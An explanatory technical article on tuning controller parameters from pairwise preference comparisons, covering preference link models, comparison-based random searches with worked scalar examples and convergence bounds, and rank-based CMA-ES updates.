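# Tuning controller parameters from pairwise preferences instead of rewards

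## What does it mean to tune a controller from comparisons, and why do without a reward?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it. A house thermostat is one, and so is the neural network that moves a robot's legs. Nearly every controller contains numbers that somebody has to choose, and choosing them well is called tuning. Engineers usually automate tuning by writing a cost or a reward, which is a formula that scores each run of the system, and having a computer search for the numbers that score best. Tuning from preferences replaces the formula with a judge, often a person, who looks at two runs and says which is better. The search uses only these comparisons.

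The controller's adjustable numbers, called its parameters, form a vector θ with d entries. At each time step the system has a state, the controller picks an input, and the system moves to its next state. The record of states and inputs over a fixed number of steps is called the trajectory, or rollout, and is written τ. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that someone only has to be able to change θ and measure what the system then does. Nobody needs the equations of the system or even the control law, so the same methods work on a proprietary controller. The great majority of the hardware studies in their review tuned fewer than ten numbers, but θ may also hold the thousands of weights of a neural network.

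In ordinary tuning, a function assigns each trajectory a cost, and the search looks for the θ with the lowest expected cost. The cost is averaged because disturbances can make two runs of the same controller differ. When only preferences are available, the usual assumption is that the judge's choices still depend on a number of this kind, the latent utility U(τ), which nobody can observe. Its negative is the latent cost. This assumption rules out a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, except by mistake, but real people may have such preferences.

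### How the answer depends on the two runs

A pairwise comparison indicates which of two trajectories is better without scoring either. The preference oracle is the source of these comparisons, and may be a passenger in a car, a program or another model. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) defines the oracle as taking two points and returning 1 or −1 to indicate which has the lower cost. The answer is partly random, so it may be wrong. A simulated oracle is a program that answers using a utility or rule known to the experimenter but not available to the search.

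In most models the risk of a wrong answer depends on how far apart the two utilities lie. A link function σ turns the difference into a probability:

P(judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(Δ), where Δ = U(τ₁) − U(τ₂)

The function rises with Δ and equals one half at zero, so a judge who faces two equally good runs in effect tosses a coin. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, trace the two common choices of σ. The older is the probit model, from Thurstone's work in 1927, which uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses the logistic curve instead:

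Probit: σ(Δ) = Φ(Δ/β)

Bradley–Terry: σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/β))

The scale β says how large a difference has to be before the judge sees it reliably. A small β means a sharp-eyed judge.

Both formulas follow from assuming that the judge perceives each utility with an independent random error and picks whichever looks larger. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) derives the probit formula from Gaussian errors with standard deviation s. The difference between the two errors is also Gaussian, with standard deviation √2·s, so the judge prefers τ₁ with probability Φ(Δ/(√2·s)), which is the probit formula with β = √2·s. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead, the result is Bradley–Terry.

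Theorists often want a cruder description of reliability. In *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026) consider an oracle that answers correctly with probability at least 1/2 + p on every pair. The margin p reaches 1/2 for a judge who never errs and approaches 0 for one who guesses. They point out that assuming a margin for every pair is convenient in proofs but optimistic, since people find near-ties hard. Under Bradley–Terry, the margin for a small difference Δ is roughly Δ/(4β), which vanishes as the two runs become equally good.

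In each round of tuning, the search proposes settings of θ, the system runs under each of them, the judge compares pairs of the resulting trajectories, and the search uses the answers to decide what to propose next. The loop has a rollout budget, which limits the number of runs, and a comparison budget, which limits the number of judgements. The two can differ a great deal. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, drew training sets of up to 1,000 comparisons from only 50 simulated runs, which is possible because 50 runs make 1,225 distinct pairs. When a person has to sit in the car for every run, the rollout budget is the tighter limit.

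### A written cost that favours a growing error

Writing down a cost sounds like the more rigorous option, and a system small enough to work out by hand shows how it can go wrong. The system comes from Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, and its state is a single number:

x' = 1.1x + 0.1u, with u = Kx

Here x is the error that the controller should remove, x' is its value one step later, and u is the control input. Without control, the error grows by 10% a step. The gain K is the only parameter, so θ = K and d = 1. The penalty at each step is x² + u², which weights error and effort equally, and each step counts 0.7 times as much as the one before it.

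Wang and colleagues add a random disturbance at every step and stop after 50 steps. Without the disturbance or the stop, the total has a closed form. Each step multiplies the error by 1.1 + 0.1K. Starting from x = 1, step t therefore costs (1 + K²)(1.1 + 0.1K)²ᵗ before discounting, and the discounted costs form a geometric series with the sum

J(K) = (1 + K²) / (1 − 0.7(1.1 + 0.1K)²)

The sum is lowest near K = −0.40, at about 5.43. Some other gains are worth setting beside it:

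| Gain K | Factor on the error per step | Error after 50 steps | Discounted cost J(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 1.10 | 117 | 6.54 |
| −0.40 | 1.06 | 18 | 5.43 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 1 | 6.67 |
| −2.26 | 0.874 | 0.001 | 13.1 |

So the best controller by this formula makes the error grow by about 6% a step, to about eighteen times its starting size after 50 steps. An engineer comparing that run with the one at K = −2.26 would immediately prefer the second, yet the formula gives it more than twice the cost. Every gain that makes the error shrink has a cost above 6.67, so switching the controller off scores better than any of them.

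This happens because the discount keeps the total cost finite. Squared error rises by about 12% a step while its weight falls by 30%, so each step adds only 79% as much to the total as the one before. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) gives the general rule for linear systems with quadratic costs. In a system x' = Ax + Bu with u = Kx and discount factor γ, the total cost is finite exactly when √γ(A + BK) is stable. This is a weaker condition than stability of A + BK, the matrix that drives the real system. In the example, any controller that lets the error grow by less than about 19.5% a step meets the weaker condition.

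The problem can also occur in a system that is stable without control. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-state example that the optimal controller makes unstable for discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12, but not for smaller or larger ones. The instability can therefore appear and disappear as someone adjusts the discount factor.

In the scalar example, the engineer can easily repair the cost by using a discount factor above 5/6 or by raising the weight on x² from 1 to 3.3. With no discounting, the optimum is K = −2.26. But adjusting the weights is not safe in general. Perdomo and colleagues exhibit a two-state matrix A such that, for any quadratic weights and any discount strong enough to keep the cost of an uncontrolled run finite, some input matrix B leaves the optimal controller unstable even though a stabilising controller exists. The engineer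 also has to notice the fault before she can repair it, and she does so by looking at the run and disliking it, which is already close to a comparison. Stenger and colleagues describe how she then tends to change the cost, optimise again and look again, so that the effort of tuning has only moved from the controller to the cost function.

Discounting is also one of the easier faults to diagnose. *RDA* (2026), which presents an AI system that writes reward functions for robots, describes writing them by hand as slow, brittle and mostly trial and error, because one number must encode several aims that often compete. Krupa and colleagues note that in many industrial settings, good performance may be difficult or impossible to measure explicitly, which leaves only an expert's qualitative judgment. Passenger comfort is a typical case. In a starker case, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, in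 *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, worked on planning medical treatment and asked what number could reasonably represent a patient's death. Even people who keep a reward may need preferences to check it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well the preferences implied by a reward function agree with those of a human stakeholder.

These objections to a formula don't apply when the goal is itself measurable, as energy use is. Comparisons help only if the judge bases them on what is really wanted. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the comparison is the sign of the difference between two noisy values of the discounted cost. A search that follows such comparisons moves toward the low-cost gain, even though the error grows under it. The judge also has to see enough of the run. After five steps, the error under K = −0.40 has reached only 1.34,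 which could be mistaken for a slow start.

### What the search gives up in exchange

A comparison shows which of two controllers is better, but not by how much. Suppose a judge always prefers the controller with the lower cost J. She prefers K = −0.40 to both K = 0 and K = −11, a gain that removes the error in one step but has a cost of 122. The differences in cost are about 1.1 and over 116, respectively, but her two answers are the same. They would also be the same if her latent cost were 2J + 5 or the logarithm of J. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues count an exact answer as one bit, whereas one query for the gradient of a cost returns d numbers that give the direction of steepest descent.

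A noisy answer gives less than one bit of information, and it gives the least where precision matters most. Suppose the judge follows J through a Bradley–Terry link with β = 1. She picks K = −0.40 over K = 0 about 75% of the time, but she picks K = −0.40 over the slightly worse K = −0.50 only 51% of the time, because their costs are 5.43 and 5.48. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* observes that the majority of repeated answers is nearly exact if the chance of error stays safely below one half. But a judge who is right 60% of the time needs about a hundred repetitions before the majority is right 98% of the time, assuming her errors are independent. Repetition doesn't help if she misreads a trajectory the same way every time.

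Using comparisons instead of a reward removes the need for a formula and gives the person an easier question to answer. Stenger and colleagues expect people to find it much harder to rate a run on a numerical scale than to say which of two runs is better. This is plausible, but they present it as an expectation, not a finding. Theiner and colleagues accept the case for comparisons but consider it inefficient to rely on preferences alone, since each one conveys much less information than a numerical evaluation and may require a physical experiment. Their own method supplements the judge's preferences with scores that are easy to obtain from a simulation.

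### Three routes from answers to parameters

Direct search adjusts θ itself, without building a model of the judge. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues study a very simple version, which stores only the current setting of θ. At each step it adds a random change to θ, compares the new setting with the old one, and keeps the new one only if it wins.

Another approach is to fit a surrogate model, a learned approximation of the latent utility as a function of θ, and use it to choose the next pair to show. The model is often a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and its uncertainty for every θ. Earlier answers continue to inform the choice of new pairs, but the model has to learn a function of d variables from one-bit answers.

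The remaining route learns a reward for each individual step and then uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program improves its behaviour from rewards. Zhang and Ying describe the standard version, which is also used to fine-tune large language models. People compare pairs of trajectories, a neural network learns the reward function that makes their answers most probable, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the controller on that reward. Because the learned reward depends on states and actions and not on θ, it can in principle be used to train a controller of a quite different design. But this route also reintroduces an explicit objective, which can now be wrong because it is learned from people's answers. The known problems Zhang and Ying list include overfitting, a shift between the trajectories that people judged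 and those that the trained controller produces, and the fact that many different rewards can explain the same answers.

Some methods fall between these routes. Krupa and colleagues learn a cost for whole trajectories and use it in model predictive control, which plans ahead by minimising a cost again at every step. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) also assumes that the performance criterion can be learned only from a person's choices between trajectories.

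The earliest work was also a hybrid. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes preference-based policy learning, a framework introduced the year before and motivated by swarm robotics. The desired behaviour belongs to the whole swarm, so nobody can specify a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do, but an expert can still recognise the better of two attempts. The robot demonstrates a controller, the expert ranks the demonstration against the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and picks a new controller to try. *APRIL* chose demonstrations more carefully to reduce the number of rankings needed, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent controller on two simulated problems.

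Akrour and colleagues searched over θ but did not model the preferences in that space, because earlier experiments had failed to learn an accurate model there. They attributed this to the expert caring about behaviour, which a small change in θ can alter greatly. Slightly changing one weight of a neural network can send a robot left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. They therefore described each trajectory by the share of time the robot spent in various sensor and motor states, and learned the utility from that description. In 2014 Busa-Fekete and colleagues did not use a preference model. They started from evolution strategies, which generate many candidate settings of θ, keep the best and sample new ones around them. Such a search uses only the ranking of the candidates, not their scores. Pairwise comparisons of rollouts could supply that ranking, so the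 search could go back to working directly in θ.

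## How can a search improve a controller by comparing two candidates at a time?

The simplest direct searches keep one setting of θ and ask the judge for one comparison at a time. They differ mainly in how they use the result, and these differences matter most near the optimum.

The scalar system of the previous section, whose discounted cost J is lowest near a gain of K = −0.40, shows this well. Let the judge always prefer the lower J, whatever its faults as a measure of good control, and let the search change K by 0.2 at a time, starting from K = 0. These are the costs that matter:

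| Gain K | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost J(K) | 8.53 | 6.54 | 5.67 | 5.43 | 5.60 | 6.04 |

### Three ways to use one answer

Noisy-comparison random search, the accept-or-reject method of El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues, draws a perturbation z from a Gaussian distribution and moves from θ to θ + z only if θ + z beats θ. In the example, z is either +0.2 or −0.2. At K = 0, a proposal of +0.2 loses, so K stays at 0. A proposal of −0.2 wins, and so does a second one, which brings K to −0.4. Both neighbours of −0.4 perform worse, so K stays there.

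Under the paired rule, the judge compares θ + z with θ − z, and the winner becomes the new θ. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues used this rule in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, where people taught a robot arm with 50 parameters to play cup-and-ball. In the example, −0.2 beats 0.2, and then −0.4 beats 0. The next two candidates are −0.2 and −0.6. Both are worse than the current gain of −0.4, but the judge doesn't compare them with it, so K has to move and goes to −0.6. The next comparison returns K to −0.4, and it keeps alternating between these two values.

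Wang and colleagues turn the answer into an estimate of the gradient, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase in cost. They draw a random direction v of length one and compare θ + δv with θ, where δ sets the size of the probe. Then they compute

g = (d/δ) · sign(cost at θ + δv − cost at θ) · v

and replace θ with θ − ηg, where η is the step size. If the probe loses, θ moves the opposite way, whereas accept-or-reject would leave it alone. With δ = 0.2 and η = 0.04, each move in the example has length 0.2. Either choice of v takes K from 0 to −0.2 and then to −0.4. At −0.4 both probes lose, so K goes to −0.6 or −0.2, depending on which direction the search happened to draw.

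| Comparisons so far | Accept-or-reject | Paired rule | Sign estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 or −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The accept-or-reject column assumes that the first two proposals move in the right direction. On average only half of proposals do, so the search needs about four comparisons to reach −0.4, while the paired rule needs two. Both methods need nearly the same number of runs of the system, because accept-or-reject can reuse the recording of its current controller and make one new run per comparison, while the paired rule makes two. The paired rule is therefore a better fit when the judge's time is scarcer than the robot's.

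A simple way to avoid the forced move is to include the current setting in the comparison. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, review a method that moves to the best of θ, θ + z and θ − z. This method would stay at −0.4, but it would need a second comparison and possibly a third run.

The search also needs correct answers from the judge to stay at the best gain. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry judge of the previous section prefers −0.6 to −0.4 in 46% of comparisons, so accept-or-reject leaves the best gain nearly half the times it proposes that move. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues propose a variant in which the judge answers N times, each time with a signed confidence between −1 and 1, and the search accepts the candidate if the sum is positive. The chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially with N, but more slowly when the two costs are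 closer, so near-ties still need many answers.

### Why the steps have to shrink

Accept-or-reject ended at −0.4 partly because −0.4 was on its grid. If it had started from −0.1, it would have stopped at −0.5, since −0.3 and −0.7 both have higher costs. A step of 0.1 would let it reach −0.4 from that start. The paired rule also does better with smaller steps. With a step of 0.1, it alternates between −0.4 and −0.5, and its largest excess over the minimum cost drops from 0.17 to 0.04.

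With many parameters, the step has to be small compared with the remaining distance to the optimum. Suppose the cost depends only on that distance, R, like the height of a round bowl. A step of length ℓ then lowers the cost only if the cosine of its angle to the direction of the optimum exceeds ℓ/(2R). With one parameter, half of all steps point straight at the optimum, so their cosine is 1. With 50 parameters, as on the robot arm, the cosine for a random direction is typically only about 0.14 in size. A step of length R then lowers the cost about once in ten thousand proposals, whereas a step of 0.28R does so about once in six. The paired rule cannot reject a step, so a step that is too long can move the search away from the optimum. In the same 50-dimensional bowl, with a perfect judge and a constant step length, the search ends up wandering at an average distance of about 4.4 step lengths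 from the optimum.

In *Gradientless Descent*, Golovin, Karro and colleagues prove a more general result for accept-or-reject search. If the sampling radius is proportional to the distance from the optimum divided by √d, a random proposal has at least a one-in-four chance of reducing the excess cost by a fixed fraction. That distance is unknown, so their algorithm tries a range of radii, each double or half the last, and moves to the best point it finds. This takes more comparisons but avoids having to guess the step size.

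An unreliable judge calls for still smaller steps. For noisy-comparison random search, El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues derive the inequality

expected decrease in cost ≥ 0.80 · p · α · ‖∇J‖ − ½ · L · k · α²

where α is the standard deviation of each entry of z, p is the judge's margin, ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient and L bounds the curvature of the cost. The number k counts the independent directions in parameter space that affect the cost at all. It appears in place of d because changes along the other directions are invisible to the judge and have no influence on what the search accepts. The gain grows in proportion to α, but the loss from curvature grows with its square. The inequality guarantees progress only while α is below about 1.6p‖∇J‖/(Lk), a limit that falls to zero as the search approaches the optimum.

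But the search never observes ‖∇J‖. *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (2019) contains a convergence theorem for steps proportional to the current cost minus the minimum, but comparisons alone don't reveal that difference. Practitioners therefore tend to fix a schedule in advance. Hindemith and colleagues multiplied their exploration rate by 0.95 after every choice, which leaves 13% of it after 40 choices. The right schedule depends on how quickly the search approaches the minimum, which isn't known in advance. If the steps shrink too soon, θ stops short of the minimum, and if they shrink too late, the search keeps trying candidates that overshoot it.

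El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues reduced the step from 0.04 to 0.004 when they tested the voting variant on six simulated locomotion tasks. The controllers were neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, with more than 65,000 parameters between those layers alone. Over five random seeds, the search was competitive with methods that learn a reward or train the policy directly on preferences, at the same query budget. This is encouraging for such a simple rule, though the simulated judge supplied a confidence score as well as a choice, and each seed used 38,400 trajectories (64 in each of 600 episodes), far more than a person could watch.

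### What the sign says about the gradient

The sign estimate works because g points uphill whether the probe wins or loses. If v points uphill, the probe loses and g points along v. If v points downhill, the probe wins and the sign reverses g, so g still points uphill. The sideways parts of v are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel on average and leave only the uphill direction. Subtracting ηg therefore moves θ downhill.

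However, the estimate doesn't measure steepness. Its length is d/δ whatever the answer to the comparison, so every step has length ηd/δ. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the slope flattens. In the example, the slope of J is 6.6 at K = 0, 2.5 at −0.2 and only 0.03 at −0.4. Wang and colleagues point out that the average of their estimates does approach zero near the optimum. This happens because the individual estimates increasingly point in opposite directions, but each one still moves θ by the full amount.

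A symmetric version compares θ + δv with θ − δv. In *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023), the search multiplies v by the sign of the answer and takes a step of length η toward the winner. If η equals δ, θ moves exactly to the winner, so the paired rule is a special case. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (2022) notes that averaging these signed directions essentially recovers the gradient's direction but not its length.

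Separating η from δ lets the judge compare two runs that look clearly different while θ moves only a little. In the example, probing 0.2 to either side and moving by 0.05 makes K alternate between −0.40 and −0.45, whereas under the paired rule it alternated between −0.40 and −0.60.

Symmetric probes also remove most of the error that curvature causes. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, split the cost near θ into a constant, a linear part g·z (with g now the true gradient) and a part E(z) that is the same for z and −z. Subtracting one probe from the other gives

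cost(θ + z) − cost(θ − z) = 2g·z

and E drops out. For a quadratic cost this is exact at any probe size. A one-sided comparison leaves g·z + E(z), and near a minimum E is positive in every direction, so it counts against the probe whichever way it points.

In the example, one-sided probes of 0.2 both lose to K whenever K lies between about −0.51 and −0.31. At K = −0.35, the cost still falls toward −0.40, but the sign estimate points left or right with equal probability. A symmetric comparison of −0.15 with −0.55 gives the right direction. Because J is not quite quadratic, the symmetric probes have equal cost at K = −0.417, while the true minimum is at −0.403.

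A smaller δ narrows the zone but makes the answers less reliable. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* quantifies this for an average of m one-sided comparisons, scaled so that each has length d/(2δ). When the judge's accuracy varies smoothly with the difference in cost, the systematic error is of order δ, or δ² if the curvature also changes smoothly. The variance is at most d²/(4δ²m), so halving δ requires four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

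The same analysis shows that a judge's mistakes can be informative. Under a Bradley–Terry link with scale β, the average estimate approaches the gradient divided by 4β as δ shrinks. The judge errs less often where the cost is steep, so her error rate provides information about steepness that a perfect judge's answers would not. But β is unknown, and comparisons alone cannot separate it from the scale of the cost.

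### A convergence theorem with a missing term

Wang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for their one-sided estimate. They assume that the curvature of the cost is at most L and that run-to-run noise has limited variance. Write s_g for the bound on the noise in the gradient and s_f for the bound on the noise in the cost, both as standard deviations. With η = 1/√T and a constant δ, the theorem states that the expected length of the gradient, averaged over T steps, is of order

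1/√T + s_g + s_f

up to logarithmic factors. More steps remove the first term. The other two form a noise floor, below which the theorem promises no further progress. The result concerns the gradient, so it can only lead to a point where the cost is flat, which need not be the best controller.

The proof splits the difference between the two observed costs into A, the slope along the probe, and B, which collects the curvature and the noise. The sign of the sum can differ from the sign of A only when B is the larger of the two. On average B is at most Lδ²/2 + 2s_f in size. Carried through to the end, the argument yields

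average gradient ≤ (1/c) · [ Dδ/(dηT) + Lηd/δ + Lδ + s_g + 4s_f/δ ]

Here D is the total decrease in expected cost, and c is the average size of one coordinate of a random unit vector, about 0.8/√d when d is large. Setting η = 1/√T makes the first two terms shrink as T grows. The term Lδ does not shrink, because δ is constant, but the theorem omits it. Under the theorem, the gradient tends to zero when there is no noise, but the proof does not establish this.

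The bound reflects a real limit of the search. If the cost is ½Lx², with a single parameter x, and the judge never errs, both probes lose whenever x is within δ/2 of zero, and the search takes a step in a random direction. It wanders through a zone where the gradient can be as large as Lδ/2, and running it for longer doesn't help. This is the same zone that appeared between −0.51 and −0.31 in the example.

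Without noise, setting δ = 1/√T and η = 1/T reduces every remaining term to order 1/√T. With noise, a smaller δ increases the term 4s_f/δ. The sum of that term and Lδ is smallest at δ = 2√(s_f/L), where it equals 4√(L·s_f). The lowest floor this argument can guarantee therefore falls only with the square root of the noise in the cost, so reducing the noise a hundredfold reduces that part of the floor tenfold. The factor 1/c also makes the floor grow with √d.

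The floor is too pessimistic for some kinds of noise. If each observed cost has independent Gaussian noise of the same size at every θ, the comparisons follow a probit link. The analysis in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* then applies, and the average estimate for small δ points along the gradient however large the noise is. Noise only shortens this average, so averaging more comparisons can get below the floor. The theorem of Wang and colleagues also has to cover noise without these properties.

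Their experiment used the scalar system from the example. Each trial began at a gain up to one unit above the optimum, and the disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05. They ran 10 trials with the sign estimate and compared it with a standard method that uses the two costs themselves and scales its step by their difference. The sign estimate converged at a comparable rate, so discarding the size of the difference slowed convergence very little in this setting. Both methods converged faster than a sign estimate with Gaussian perturbations.

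This experiment is an easy test. In one dimension a random unit direction is either +1 or −1, so the experiment leaves out the main difficulty of a larger problem, finding a good direction among many. Wang and colleagues also tuned η and δ carefully for each method to get its best performance. Someone with only a judge's answers would have no cost curve to guide that tuning. Wang and colleagues report that the gain kept oscillating after the cost had settled, and they attribute this to the cost being flat near its minimum. In the example, moving K from −0.4 to −0.5 raises J by less than 1%, so steps of constant length can keep changing K there with little effect on J.

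### Comparing a running system with its own recent past

So far the search could run each candidate separately and show the judge two complete trajectories. An occupied building offers no such opportunity, because the heating is always on and each setting starts from whatever temperature the last one left behind. Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, adapt the sign estimate to systems of this kind. They tune the input u of a plant that is already stable, such as a heating level, and leave its internal controller alone. At every time step k:

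1. The search draws a random unit direction v_k and applies the input u_k + δv_k.
2. The plant moves to its next state.
3. The user says whether the present state and input are better than those of one step earlier.
4. The search moves u by η/(2δ) along v_k if the answer is yes, and by the same amount against v_k if it is no.

Each new state is used in two comparisons, first as the new candidate and then as the reference, so the method needs one new evaluation per step instead of two. The reference came from a different random direction, but this mostly adds noise because that direction is independent of v_k. Delay is a bigger problem. A slow plant has not settled when the user answers, so she is partly judging the effects of inputs from several steps ago.

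The one-bit answer helps with stability because u moves by exactly η/(2δ) however strongly the user feels, and a stable plant stays near its steady state when its input changes in small steps. Wang, Xu and Jones prove this with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the plant is from the steady state for its current input. Their bound is useful only if the function's value falls by more than half in each time step while the input is constant. Not every stable plant settles that fast, but an engineer could meet the condition by leaving more time between questions.

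They also prove that u approaches the best input if the latent cost is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The expected squared distance shrinks geometrically until it reaches a remainder, which they give as a term of order δ plus a term due to the plant's delay. However, the proof mistakenly uses η² for the squared length of a step, while the update rule gives η²/(4δ²). With the correct value, the remainder includes a term proportional to η/δ², so reducing δ alone eventually makes the guarantee worse. To shrink that term, η has to fall faster than δ².

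The first simulation used δ = 0.5, where the two expressions are equal, so it could not have exposed the slip. The search had to bring both states of a two-state plant to 100, and it ran 20 times on a fast plant and a slow one. Its final accuracy was similar to that of an idealised version in which the plant settles instantly, but on the slow plant it overshot further and fluctuated more. With η = 0.1, each answer moved the input by 0.1. Starting from zero input, the search would need more than 700 answers to reach the target, even if every step were perfectly aimed.

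The second simulation looked for the most comfortable room temperature in a 13-state model of a building. The simulated occupant's preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model, with a standard index of thermal dissatisfaction as the latent cost. That index is not convex in temperature, so the convergence theorem does not apply. After careful tuning of η and δ, the average temperature over 20 runs still tracked the optimum without a large overshoot. It did so faster when the occupant made no mistakes. The simulated occupant answered at every time step, which would be demanding for a person working in the room.

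## How do evolution strategies turn a ranking into better parameters?

An evolution strategy works from a ranked batch of candidates. In CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), the rankings also determine how long the steps are and in which directions they are longest, whereas the searches in the previous section require the user to choose in advance how fast the steps shrink.

### One generation of CMA-ES

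CMA-ES stores a mean m, a step size α and a d × d covariance matrix C. The mean is its current guess at θ, and C gives the shape of the cloud of candidates around it. The cloud is round when C is the identity matrix and stretched or tilted otherwise. Martin and Collins (2026), in *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, break each generation into four steps: draw the candidates, evaluate them, sort them, and update m, α and C. The candidates are

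θₖ = m + α·yₖ, for k = 1, …, λ

where each yₖ is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets the default λ at 4 plus 3 ln d rounded down, which makes 6 candidates for two parameters and 14 for 35.

Take a controller with two gains. Let the search start at m = (0, 0) with α = 1 and a round cloud, so that each candidate equals its step y. The judge's latent cost, which the search never sees, is (θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 1)². One possible batch looks like this after ranking:

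| Rank | Candidate | Latent cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 0.6) | 2.72 | 0.64 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.3) | 6.34 | 0.28 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.5) | 7.09 | 0.08 |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.9) | 10.90 | 0 |
| 5 | (−1.1, 0.2) | 17.45 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.9, −0.7) | 18.10 | 0 |

The weights depend only on the ranks. With six candidates, rank k has the raw weight log(3.5) − log(k), where 3.5 is (λ + 1)/2. That gives 1.25, 0.56 and 0.15 for the best three and negative numbers for the others. Dividing the positive weights by their sum gives 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. The new mean is the weighted average of the best three:

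m = 0.64·(1.4, 0.6) + 0.28·(0.5, 1.3) + 0.08·(0.8, −0.5) = (1.10, 0.71)

The cost at the mean falls from 10 to 3.70. The best candidate had an even lower cost, but the mean depends less on any single answer from the judge. If she had swapped the best two, the mean would have moved to (0.78, 0.96), where the cost is 4.93. Her ordering of the worst three doesn't affect the mean.

To control the step size, CMA-ES keeps a fading sum of the mean's recent moves, called the evolution path p. Let ȳ be the weighted average of the selected steps, here (1.10, 0.71). The two updates are

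p ← (1 − a)·p + √(a(2 − a)·μ_eff) · C^(−1/2)·ȳ

α ← α · exp[(a/b) · (‖p‖/E − 1)]

The constant a sets how quickly old moves fade from the path, and b damps the change in α. The factor C^(−1/2) rescales each move so that its length counts equally in every direction. The effective number of candidates in the average, μ_eff, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, about 2.0 here. With these factors, a path built from random rankings has average length E, the mean length of a standard Gaussian vector (1.25 in two dimensions). If the path is longer than that, successive moves point in similar directions, and the search could travel the same distance in fewer, longer steps. If it is shorter, successive moves are cancelling each other because the steps are too long.

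With Hansen's default constants, the path in the example has length 1.55 and α rises by 8%. If the next rescaled move is just as long and points the same way, α rises by another 33%, but if it points the opposite way, α falls by 13%. The paired rule in the previous section produced such reversals when it alternated between −0.4 and −0.6. CMA-ES would respond to them by shortening its steps, without a schedule.

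The remaining update changes the shape of the cloud:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)·C + c₁·q·qᵀ + c₂·Σ wᵢ·yᵢ·yᵢᵀ

Here yᵢ is the step with rank i, wᵢ is its weight, and the sum covers the selected steps. Each product yᵢ·yᵢᵀ adds variance along the line through yᵢ, so similar steps become more likely in the next generation. But y and −y give the same matrix, so this term cannot distinguish steady travel from zigzagging. The vector q, a second evolution path built like p but without the rescaling, makes this distinction because opposite moves cancel in it. In the example, the cloud ends the generation about 25% wider in the direction the mean moved and slightly narrower across it.

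Hansen's full version gives the worse half of the candidates negative weights in the update of C, which reduces variance along the directions of failed steps. It also stops adding moves to q while p is unusually long, so that C does not stretch too fast when α is too small.

The cloud's shape matters because controller parameters rarely have equal effects. One gain may need adjusting to the second decimal while another can double without much consequence, and the cost then resembles a long, narrow valley. A round cloud has to shrink to the valley's width and then moves along it slowly. For a quadratic cost, the ideal C is proportional to the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which makes the search behave as if the valley were a round bowl. Hansen reports good intuition and strong empirical evidence for this, but no rigorous proof.

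Learning the shape is slow because C has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries and each generation supplies only a few steps. Hansen therefore keeps c₁ near 2/d² and c₂ near μ_eff/d². The mean and the step size adapt much sooner than the shape.

### What changes when the utility changes

These updates use the candidates in ranked order but not their cost values. Replacing the latent cost with its square root, its logarithm or any other increasing function of it therefore leaves every weight unchanged. With the same random draws, the search visits exactly the same points.

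That holds only if the ranking stays the same, as it does with a judge who never errs. A Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 prefers the best candidate in the table to the second best 97% of the time, but would do so only 70% of the time if her latent cost were the logarithm of the one in the table. Taking the logarithm preserves the true order but changes how often she reports it correctly, which changes the likely path of the search.

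If the judge guesses, the search is not biased in any direction, because Hansen designed the updates so that random rankings leave m, C and the logarithm of α unchanged on average, although m still moves randomly. If the judge does better than guessing but makes mistakes, the path length is a less reliable guide to the step size. Hansen notes that it fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when the cost is very noisy.

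Multiplying the mean's move by a factor below one, with a correspondingly larger α, can help. This lets the size of the test steps be set separately from the size of the move, as δ and η did in the sign estimate. It is relevant to a difficulty Martin and Collins describe, that candidates close together are hard to sort, especially where the cost is nearly flat.

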